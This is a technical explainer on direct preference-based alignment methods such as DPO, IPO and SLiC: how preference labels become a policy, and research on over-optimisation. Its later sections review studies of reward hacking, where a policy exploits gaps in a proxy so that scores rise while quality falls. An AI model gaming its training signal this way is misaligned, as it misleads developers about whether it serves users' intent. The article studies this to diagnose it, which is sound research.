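# Preference data as a proxy for human intent in alignment methods without a reward model

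## How direct methods turn preference labels into a policy

A large language model learns most of what it can do in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The documents contain both good and bad answers, and a model fresh from pretraining will produce either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a model should know about a misconception held by half of all people, but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

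Developers therefore train the model further, often on comparisons between answers. A person (the annotator, or rater) reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes similar answers more likely. In the classical version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced.

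Developers use these comparisons as a stand-in for human intent, meaning what the people a model serves want from it on reflection. A labeller's choice is evidence of that intent, but its quality is uncertain, and methods without a reward model train the policy almost directly on that evidence.

### Preference pairs and the classical route

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is worth checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A prompt with two responses and a label showing which one the rater preferred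 is called a preference pair. The preferred response is the chosen one and the other is the rejected one. The pair does not record whether the rater liked the correct name, the caution or the fuller sentence.

RLHF uses pairs like this in the middle of a longer process. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. But good answers are expensive to write, and as Liu and colleagues point out, qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to specify with a single correct answer, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer. So the fine-tuned model next produces two responses to each of many prompts, and raters compare them.

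To turn the comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how a rater's choice comes about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

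The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the first is chosen over the second. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Only this difference matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, and no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of the scores. Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one.

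Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The fine-tuned model from the start of the process serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

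averaged over prompts. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference: it is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference, and a small $\beta$ lets the policy move further. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited range of text. Far from that range its scores can be wrong, and a policy in search of high scores may well find the places where they are wrong in its favour.

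The usual algorithm for this search is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy a little at a time. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *SLiC-HF* that PPO adds a reward network and a value network (which estimates expected reward), that each can be as large as the policy, and that developers usually keep both in memory throughout training. Sampling text inside the training loop also slows every step.

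### Deriving direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, divide the objective by $\beta$ and flip its sign, so that the task becomes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling, so that the results add up to one:

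$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise can be written as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

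This formula is older than DPO, and on its own it is of little practical use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Let $\rho^*(y)$ stand for the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the optimal policy raises or lowers the probability of a response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

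$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Every reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy reveals the reward up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs no more than that. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(y_1) - \beta \log \rho^*(y_2)\big).$$

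The intractable sum has gone, and so has the reward model. What is left expresses the raters' choices through probabilities that a language model computes anyway. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. With $\rho_\theta$ for the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to the reference policy, the loss is

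$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big].$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference policy in the denominator of $\rho_\theta$, rather than as a separate term.

The quantity $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$ is called the implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that this form can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Their paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this result.

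For each preference pair, a gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)$. The weight is about 0.95 when the rejected response's implicit reward is three points higher than the chosen response's, and about 0.05 when it is three points lower. Pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the label therefore get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the model could degenerate.

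### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B the same probability, 75% of raters prefer A, and $\beta = 1$.

In the classical approach, the reward model has to reproduce the 75%, so it needs a score difference $d$ with $\sigma(d) = 0.75$, which gives $d = \log 3$, or about 1.1. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Since the reference probabilities are equal and $\beta = 1$, the odds of A against B are $\exp(\log 3) = 3$.

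The reference terms cancel, so DPO's optimal policy satisfies $\sigma\big(\log \pi(A)/\pi(B)\big) = 0.75$. This again gives odds of 3 to 1, which matches the raters' split between A and B.

The policy's odds match the raters' 3-to-1 odds here because $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy favors neither response. In general, the policy's odds are the reference's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. With the same even reference, $\beta = 5$ gives a policy that prefers A by only about 1.25 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it prefers A by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to 1, so it almost never produces B, even though a quarter of the raters preferred B. Both values of $\beta$ are plausible, since Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one of their experiments. A small $\beta$ can therefore turn a majority preference among raters into near-certainty in the policy, even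 if the majority was wrong.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that RLHF and DPO share an optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds. They also show that this remains true when the model does not hold, provided that some finite set of scores fits the preferences best. Real datasets often violate this condition. If A beats B in every recorded comparison, the best-fitting difference in scores is infinite, and the optimal DPO policy gives B a probability of zero however large $\beta$ is. Classical RLHF has the same infinite target, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice stop well short of it, and that this underfitting keeps the policy closer to the reference. RLHF and DPO can therefore produce different policies even when they share a theoretical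 optimum.

### Other losses on the same gap

DPO's logistic loss is one choice among several. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write the whole family as a single formula. Each method minimises the average of $g(u)$ over the preference pairs, where $g$ is a convex function and $u$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared loss, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and stays there. The table also gives the gap in implicit reward that minimises each average loss when a share $p$ of raters prefers one response, for $1/2 < p < 1$, and what this means for the example above.

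| Method | $g(u)$ | Gap $u$ at the optimum | Odds of A to B with $p = 0.75$, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(u)$ | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ | 3.0 to 1 |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | $2p-1$ | 1.6 to 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-u)$ | $1$ | 2.7 to 1 |

The three losses produce three different policies from identical labels. On each label for A, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap widens, though by less and less, so only the labels from raters who chose B limit the gap. The squared loss penalises a gap beyond its target of one. The hinge loss on each label for A stops falling once the gap reaches one, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority lead to the same policy. By choosing the loss (and $\beta$), developers decide how strongly a policy should follow a divided set of raters, which the labels do not determine.

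The original papers write two of these losses differently from the unified formula. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues apply the squared loss to the gap in log-ratios before multiplying by $\beta$, with a target of $1/(2\beta)$. The unified formula gives a target of $1/\beta$, twice as large, so the same $\beta$ sets a different target in each version. They designed IPO to keep the pull towards the reference policy effective when labels are unanimous, which it does by optimising the probability of winning a comparison directly, without hidden Bradley-Terry scores. Zhao and colleagues apply the hinge loss to plain log-probabilities, without a reference policy, and limit how far the model moves with an extra term that rewards it for reproducing a target text. Most of the versions they tested also used a separately trained ranking or reward model to label fresh samples. Only SLiC-HF-direct learns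 from the human pairs alone.

The many later variants include ORPO, which needs no reference policy, and SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over the length of a response. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), Lambert judges the choice among these variants far less important than the starting model and the data.

### What the shortcut removes and what it leaves

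Direct methods need no separate reward network and, in their basic form, no sampling during training. The developer needs a fixed set of preference pairs, the policy, and a reference policy whose probabilities can be cached before training. The original experiments suggested that this simplification did not reduce performance. In a controlled test, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the classifier's own scores. However, the classifier had also produced the preference pairs, so the test measures how well DPO optimises, not how well human labels reflect intent. On summaries of Reddit posts, with human preference data, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61%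 of the time, against 57% for PPO. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, several later comparisons put DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning.

Direct methods use the same preference labels as methods that train a reward model. Manning's textbook chapter *Direct-alignment algorithms* describes direct methods as solving the same problem "with literally the same data". According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the quality of a DPO policy still depends heavily on how accurate and representative those data are.

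Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in classical RLHF: that a score for each response can replace comparisons between responses, and that a reward model remains accurate on text unlike its training data. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first, so it still assumes that labels come from such scores. IPO drops the first as well, but it still treats each label as a draw from a single probability, averaged over all the people who might have been asked. All of these methods also learn a score, the implicit reward, which can misrepresent what people want just as an explicit reward can.

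Lambert writes that developers of leading models still use direct methods "extensively" because they are simple, although he expects investment to shift back towards reinforcement learning now that reasoning models depend on it. Most of the popular datasets for direct methods are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the responses. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two models from 2025, developers took the chosen responses from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one, so model size determines the label instead of a rater's judgement.

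Even when humans do the rating, their intent reaches the policy only after several conversions. A rater with some idea of a good answer compares two particular answers, neither of which may be what they wanted. The label records which one they prefer, but usually not how strongly or why. The loss converts labels from many people into a target for the gap between two responses. Optimisation then turns these targets into a policy that assigns a probability to every possible response, including those nobody compared. Errors can enter at each conversion. Collecting more labels averages out raters' random mistakes, but if raters share a taste for something that has little to do with quality, or differ from the people the model serves, more labels only make the policy fit the wrong preferences more precisely.

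Optimisation can make such errors worse. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A preference label may track intent quite well across the answers a model ordinarily gives, but badly across those it gives after training has pushed hard for whatever raters tend to mark as better. Researchers first raised this objection against reward models. The DPO paper left open whether it also applies to direct methods. It reported a slight fall in performance late in one training run and raised over-optimisation, in which the proxy keeps improving while true quality stalls or drops, as a possible cause. A year later Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reported that direct methods commonly deteriorate in this way, often before completing one pass through the dataset.

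## Over-optimisation measured in models trained without a reward model

Researchers first measured over-optimisation in classical RLHF, where the proxy is a separate network whose scores can be recorded throughout training. True quality is harder to track, because human raters cannot judge every checkpoint of every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model. They trained a proxy reward model on preference pairs labelled by the gold model, then trained the policy against the proxy alone. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

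In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of set-up to find where the proxy goes wrong. They sorted the policy's responses by whether they contained any token (a word or piece of a word) that was very unlikely given the text the proxy had learned from. In three runs of PPO, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons when the responses contained no such token, but on only 58–62% when they did, where guessing would give 50%. Responses with such tokens became more common as training went on, so training relied increasingly on scores that were not much better than chance.

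A similar pattern appeared without a gold model. With GPT-4o as the judge, a policy trained by PPO against a 7-billion-parameter reward model was compared with the model it started from. It won 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158 steps, while its score from the reward model rose throughout.

Direct methods have no reward model to mislead the policy, so one might expect them to escape this problem.

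### Direct methods on Reddit summaries

In their 2024 paper on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. They trained models with all 63 combinations of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), seven values of $\beta$ and three sizes of the open language model Pythia (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the same task, then made one pass through the pairs. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries of held-out posts with those in the dataset, randomising the order to control for position bias. The model's win rate, the share of comparisons it won, served as a proxy for true quality.

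For all three losses, the win rate of the policy's summaries rises and then falls as the KL divergence from the reference policy grows. This pattern appears across the end points of runs with different values of $\beta$ and also within single runs. With a small $\beta$, and so a large KL budget, most of the 6.9B runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the pass. After that, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept rising.

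A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or roughly 180 updates at the paper's batch size of 128. The learning rate was still climbing to its full value for the first 150, which left only about 30 updates at the full rate. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per run. Each evaluation also used just 256 posts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about three percentage points. The evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is that the same pattern recurs across many runs.

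The 1B models moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models did for the same $\beta$, performed worst and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B models were less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO they showed little or none.

IPO generally did better than the other two losses, and it ended with a lower KL divergence at the same $\beta$. The lower divergence is partly due to the loss itself, because IPO's target for the gap in implicit reward is smaller than DPO's. A fair comparison of the two therefore needs policies with equal KL divergence, which equal values of $\beta$ do not guarantee.

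Developers cannot easily detect the decline from the metrics they normally watch. One such metric is the implicit reward's accuracy, meaning how often it scores the chosen response in a preference pair above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The preference loss was no better as a guide, although a lower loss usually does go with a better model in pretraining and instruction tuning. To stop at the peak, a developer has to sample responses from several checkpoints and have a person or another model judge them.

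### The fitted curve

Gao and colleagues had summarised the classical hump with a formula for the gold reward in terms of distance from the reference policy:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that researchers fit to the results. The $a$ term gives a steady gain with distance, and the $b \log d$ term eats into that gain as the distance grows. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\log d$, which is zero at

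$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}.$$

The reward peaks at this distance, where $R(d^*) = b\,d^*$. It falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ (about 2.7) times $d^*$. Because the KL divergence is $d^2$, the policy has lost its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues replaced $R$ with the GPT-4 win rate and found that the formula described direct methods well. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic curve in $d$. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from taking the square root of the KL divergence, and the experiments give little reason to prefer the logarithm to a quadratic in $d$.

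The choice between the quadratic and logarithmic formulas would matter for predictions far beyond the peak, and only data from runs that went well past the peak could be used to distinguish them. Suppose a policy performs best at a KL divergence of 16, so that $d^* = 4$. The quadratic formula is symmetric around its peak, so it returns to its starting value of zero at $d = 8$, a KL divergence of 64. The logarithmic formula returns to zero at $d \approx 10.9$, a KL divergence of about 118.

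The formula also gives $R = 0$ at $d = 0$. This suits a reward measured relative to the starting point, but it cannot describe raw win rates near the start, because the reference policy already wins some comparisons. Even if the formula fits completed runs well, a developer cannot use it to predict where the next run will peak without a rule for how $a$ and $b$ vary. For methods with a separate reward model, Gao and colleagues could relate $a$ and $b$ to the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, but a direct method has no such model to measure.

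### Other models, tasks and judges

The main experiments used small models, one task and one judge. Rafailov and colleagues write that they lacked the computing power for larger models. They repeated the test for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found similar trends.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. The task was again summarising Reddit posts, but a gold reward model both labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. At $\beta = 0.01$, scores for DPO and most of the modified versions peaked after 30–40% of the data, then declined as the KL divergence grew. Several of those versions included extra terms meant to prevent over-optimisation.

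In this experiment, the same model labelled the comparisons and judged the results, and the policies still declined. When humans write the labels and GPT-4 judges the results, a late decline might only mean that the humans and GPT-4 disagree about good summaries and the policy has followed the humans. That could not have happened here, so over-optimisation can occur even when the labels exactly reflect the judge's preferences, because a finite set of comparisons leaves most responses unrated.

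Results on somewhat larger models are more encouraging. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to general instructions. DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B from 26.0% to 40.3%, and that of Mistral 7B from 17.1% to 26.8%. These scores come from the end of training, so they do not rule out an earlier and higher peak, but they show that a full DPO run can leave a model much better than it was at the start.

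Lee and colleagues also tracked Llama 3 8B over a single pass through the training data and saw the KL divergence and the win rate rise together. But that run used their own method, which adjusts $\beta$ separately for each pair, so it does not show how plain DPO would have behaved.

None of these experiments goes beyond 8 billion parameters. The Pythia results suggest that larger models over-optimise less at a given budget, but three sizes from one family are a weak basis for extrapolating to models many times larger.

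The dependence on model judges may be a more serious limitation, because the choice of judge can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues compared plain DPO with a version that penalises length, using Anthropic's conversations. The penalised version had a win rate of 83.9% against 81.8% for plain DPO when a trained reward model was the judge, but 58.0% against 71.1% when GPT-4 was. A model judge is another proxy for human intent, with its own biases. These studies measured where a judge's scores peak, and how well responses match what users would want on reflection may peak earlier or later.

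### Overfitting or reward hacking?

Dai and colleagues accept that DPO deteriorates, but they attribute this to overfitting to the training pairs rather than to reward over-optimisation. In their view, reward over-optimisation arises when a policy explores, produces responses unlike the reward model's training data, and receives scores that are too high. They conclude that DPO avoids this because it learns only from the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a fixed dataset and doesn't use a reward model to score responses.

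Their experiment gives limited support to this conclusion. With Alpaca-7B as the starting model, DPO's responses beat PPO's in 62% of comparisons, which Dai and colleagues attribute to severe over-optimisation in PPO. But their standard PPO baseline had no KL penalty, whereas DPO's loss has a built-in pull towards the reference policy. The result shows that DPO did better than PPO without a KL penalty, but not whether DPO also over-optimised.

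Distinguishing overfitting from reward hacking is useful because they call for different remedies. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples, so that its predictions get worse on new examples from the same source. More preference pairs of the same kind would help. In reward hacking, as researchers describe it for classical RLHF, the reward model may still predict new pairs from the same source as well as before, but its scores become unreliable when the policy writes responses unlike those in the pairs. The developer then needs labels on the responses that the policy writes now.

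Several existing results are hard to explain by overfitting alone. In the Pythia runs, the decline often began during the first pass through the data, when the model had seen no pair twice and had little opportunity to memorise any. Overfitting should also make the implicit reward less accurate on held-out pairs as the summaries get worse. Rafailov and colleagues measured accuracy and loss on held-out prompts and found no clear relation between either and the win rate. This does not show that accuracy held steady while quality fell, and measurements on 256 prompts are noisy. Still, a developer who checked for overfitting using held-out accuracy or loss would probably have missed the decline.

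Dai and colleagues also acknowledge, citing Xu and colleagues (2024), that one of DPO's weaknesses is that it tends to favour responses outside the training distribution. Their definition of overfitting does not cover this failure on unfamiliar responses.

Successful remedies have not established what causes over-optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by a weight that shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce the two responses, and they cap the weight to keep training stable. With this change, the policy stopped moving at a KL divergence of about 30 and its win rate did not decline. They designed the method to correct for the difference between the dataset and the policy's current responses, so its success fits the view that unfamiliar responses cause over-optimisation. But they point out that the method behaves much like early stopping, which is also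 a standard remedy for overfitting.

Comparisons with online methods, which sample new responses during training, are more informative, but their results are also mixed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that online methods also over-optimise, but lose less quality than methods that use a fixed dataset. This would be expected if stale data were part of the problem. However, the same experiments suggested that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed dataset could convincingly explain the difference.

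#### What counts as the proxy

To apply the classical test for reward hacking, one needs a proxy score that rises while quality falls. For a direct method the obvious candidate is the implicit reward. Its average over the policy's own responses follows from the definitions of the implicit reward and the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

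Because $\beta$ is constant within a run, a plot of win rate against KL divergence is also a plot of win rate against the policy's average implicit reward. Past the peak in win rate, this proxy keeps rising while quality drops, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

However, the equation holds for every policy, including one that drifts at random, so any movement away from the reference policy raises the average implicit reward, whether or not the policy is exploiting a flaw. In classical RLHF, developers train the proxy before the policy changes, so the score it gives can fall as well as rise, and a rise is informative. This may be why Rafailov and colleagues write that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for direct methods, even though they find the same pattern of decline.

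A more informative experiment would train a separate reward model on the same preference pairs, freeze it, and use it to score successive checkpoints of a DPO run. If the scores kept rising while people judged the responses to be worse, the policy would be exploiting errors that a reward model also learns from those labels. If the scores fell along with quality, a reward model trained on the pairs could detect the decline, and the problem would be how direct training generalises from them.

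Rafailov and colleagues also argue that direct training may consult an implicit reward on text outside the dataset, even though it samples nothing. A language model writes one token at a time, and under their interpretation its probabilities encode an estimate of the value of each possible next token. Let $A(t)$ be the estimated reward for choosing token $t$ and continuing from there. The value of the text so far is then

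$$V = \beta \log \sum_{t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(t)\, e^{A(t)/\beta}.$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens, including those that never follow this text in the data. As $\beta$ goes from large to small, $V$ moves from near the average of $A(t)$ under the reference policy to near the largest $A(t)$, even if that estimate is wrong.

Suppose 100 next tokens are equally likely under the reference policy and each has a true value of zero, but the model wrongly assigns a value of one to a single token that is missing from the data. This error raises $V$ by 0.017 when $\beta = 1$, by 0.54 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by 0.95 when $\beta = 0.01$. A small $\beta$ lets one mistaken estimate about unseen text dominate $V$, which would help explain why runs with wide KL budgets decline soonest. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism but do not isolate it in their language-model experiments.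 They also prove that a policy can minimise the loss while favouring responses nobody rated.

#### The choice of name

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward hacking as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward and a lower true reward. Their definition does not require the proxy to be a separate network, and they count DPO among the methods that push policies into a proxy's blind spots. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also applies the terms reward hacking and Goodhart effects to direct objectives optimised beyond the coverage of their data. Dai and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, as requiring a reward model that scores newly generated responses, so their definition excludes DPO even if the quality of its outputs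 falls.

"Over-optimisation" is the safer term for the decline measured in these experiments because it doesn't imply a cause. "Reward hacking" means that the policy gains by exploiting a particular flaw in the proxy, so it fits best where researchers have identified the flaw, such as raters' preference for longer answers.

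## Why the training loss can favour responses nobody rated

A preference dataset covers a tiny part of what a model can write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, while the Reddit experiments used about 92,000 pairs across all prompts. The policy a direct method trains still assigns a probability to every response. In their 2024 paper on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preference loss leaves the probability of unrated responses largely undetermined, which they offer as a reason direct methods can over-optimise without a reward model.

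### Many policies with the same loss

Their argument starts by writing the policy as a long list of numbers, $\ell$, with one entry for every prompt and possible response. Each entry is the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Each preference pair then becomes a "query vector" $q_i$ of the same length, with $+1$ at the chosen response, $-1$ at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The product $q_i^\top \ell$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, so the general loss for direct methods becomes

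$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top \ell\big).$$

The query vectors form the rows of a matrix $Q$. If training changes $\ell$ by $\delta$ and $Q\delta = 0$, every difference stays the same, and so does the loss. The set of all such changes is the null space of $Q$. Because $Q$ has far more columns (one for each possible response) than rows (one for each pair), its null space is enormous.

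The changed numbers must still describe a policy, with probabilities that add up to one for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues, adapting a proposition from Hejna and colleagues, show that the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to unrated responses if two conditions hold: some change that affects only rated responses lies in the null space, and every prompt has at least one response missing from the data. Starting from any minimum, one can lower the log-probabilities of rated responses in a way that leaves the loss unchanged. The probabilities then add up to less than one. Giving the missing probability to an unrated response restores the total without changing the loss, because that response has a zero in every query vector.

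Any preference pair satisfies the condition on rated responses, because subtracting the same amount from both responses' log-probabilities does not change their difference. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder one to meet and suggest that conflicting labels can satisfy it, but conflicting labels are not needed for that. They matter because they give DPO's loss a minimum at a finite gap, which unanimous labels do not.

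One example has a single prompt, three possible responses and two labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. Nobody has rated $y_3$. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, whatever that probability is.

| $\pi(y_1)$ | $\pi(y_2)$ | $\pi(y_3)$ | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
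|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.693 | 1.08 |

Rafailov and colleagues also give $(0, 0, 1)$ as a minimum. Strictly, the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are undefined there, but a policy can get arbitrarily close to that point and still fit the labels perfectly. A model that almost always writes $y_3$ therefore has the same loss as one that never does, although no rater has seen $y_3$.

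The DPO loss can favour responses nobody rated even though its derivation begins with an objective that includes a KL penalty. The derivation is correct when the data determine the reward of every response. A finite dataset determines only the differences in reward between responses that comparisons connect, and the pull towards the reference policy applies only to those differences.

### What the KL penalty adds in classical RLHF

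A separate reward model trained on the same two labels would be just as undetermined. It would learn equal scores for $y_1$ and $y_2$, but its score for $y_3$ would depend on how the network generalises.

The difference comes in the reinforcement-learning stage, where the algorithm samples responses from the current policy and computes the KL penalty on those samples. When the policy moves probability to $y_3$, it starts to produce $y_3$ and the penalty rises. If the reward model gives all three responses the same score, moving away from the reference policy adds to the penalty and earns no extra reward, so the reference policy is the single best policy.

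The KL term offers much less protection against a wrong score. If the reward model overrates $y_3$ by one point, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of $y_3$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. The probability of $y_3$ then rises from 33% to 58% at $\beta = 1$, and to 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues note that the KL term alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking in classical RLHF.

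### Where training goes in practice

The null-space argument shows which policies the loss allows, but not which of them training will reach. In the three-response example, the gradients from the two labels cancel at the reference policy, so a model starting there would on average stay there. Whether a real network moves towards unrated responses depends on how its parameters link one response to another.

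Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a toy model of text generation. A small recurrent neural network made three choices in a row, each from three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three example sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the preference pair, often concentrating it on a few of them, and the probability of the chosen sequence could also fall. The results were noisy. In one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, and three repeated runs distributed the rest differently.

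We would expect this noise if many solutions fit the data equally well and chance decided among them. But Rafailov and colleagues deliberately made the data extremely scarce, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it is in a language model trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

### Likelihood displacement

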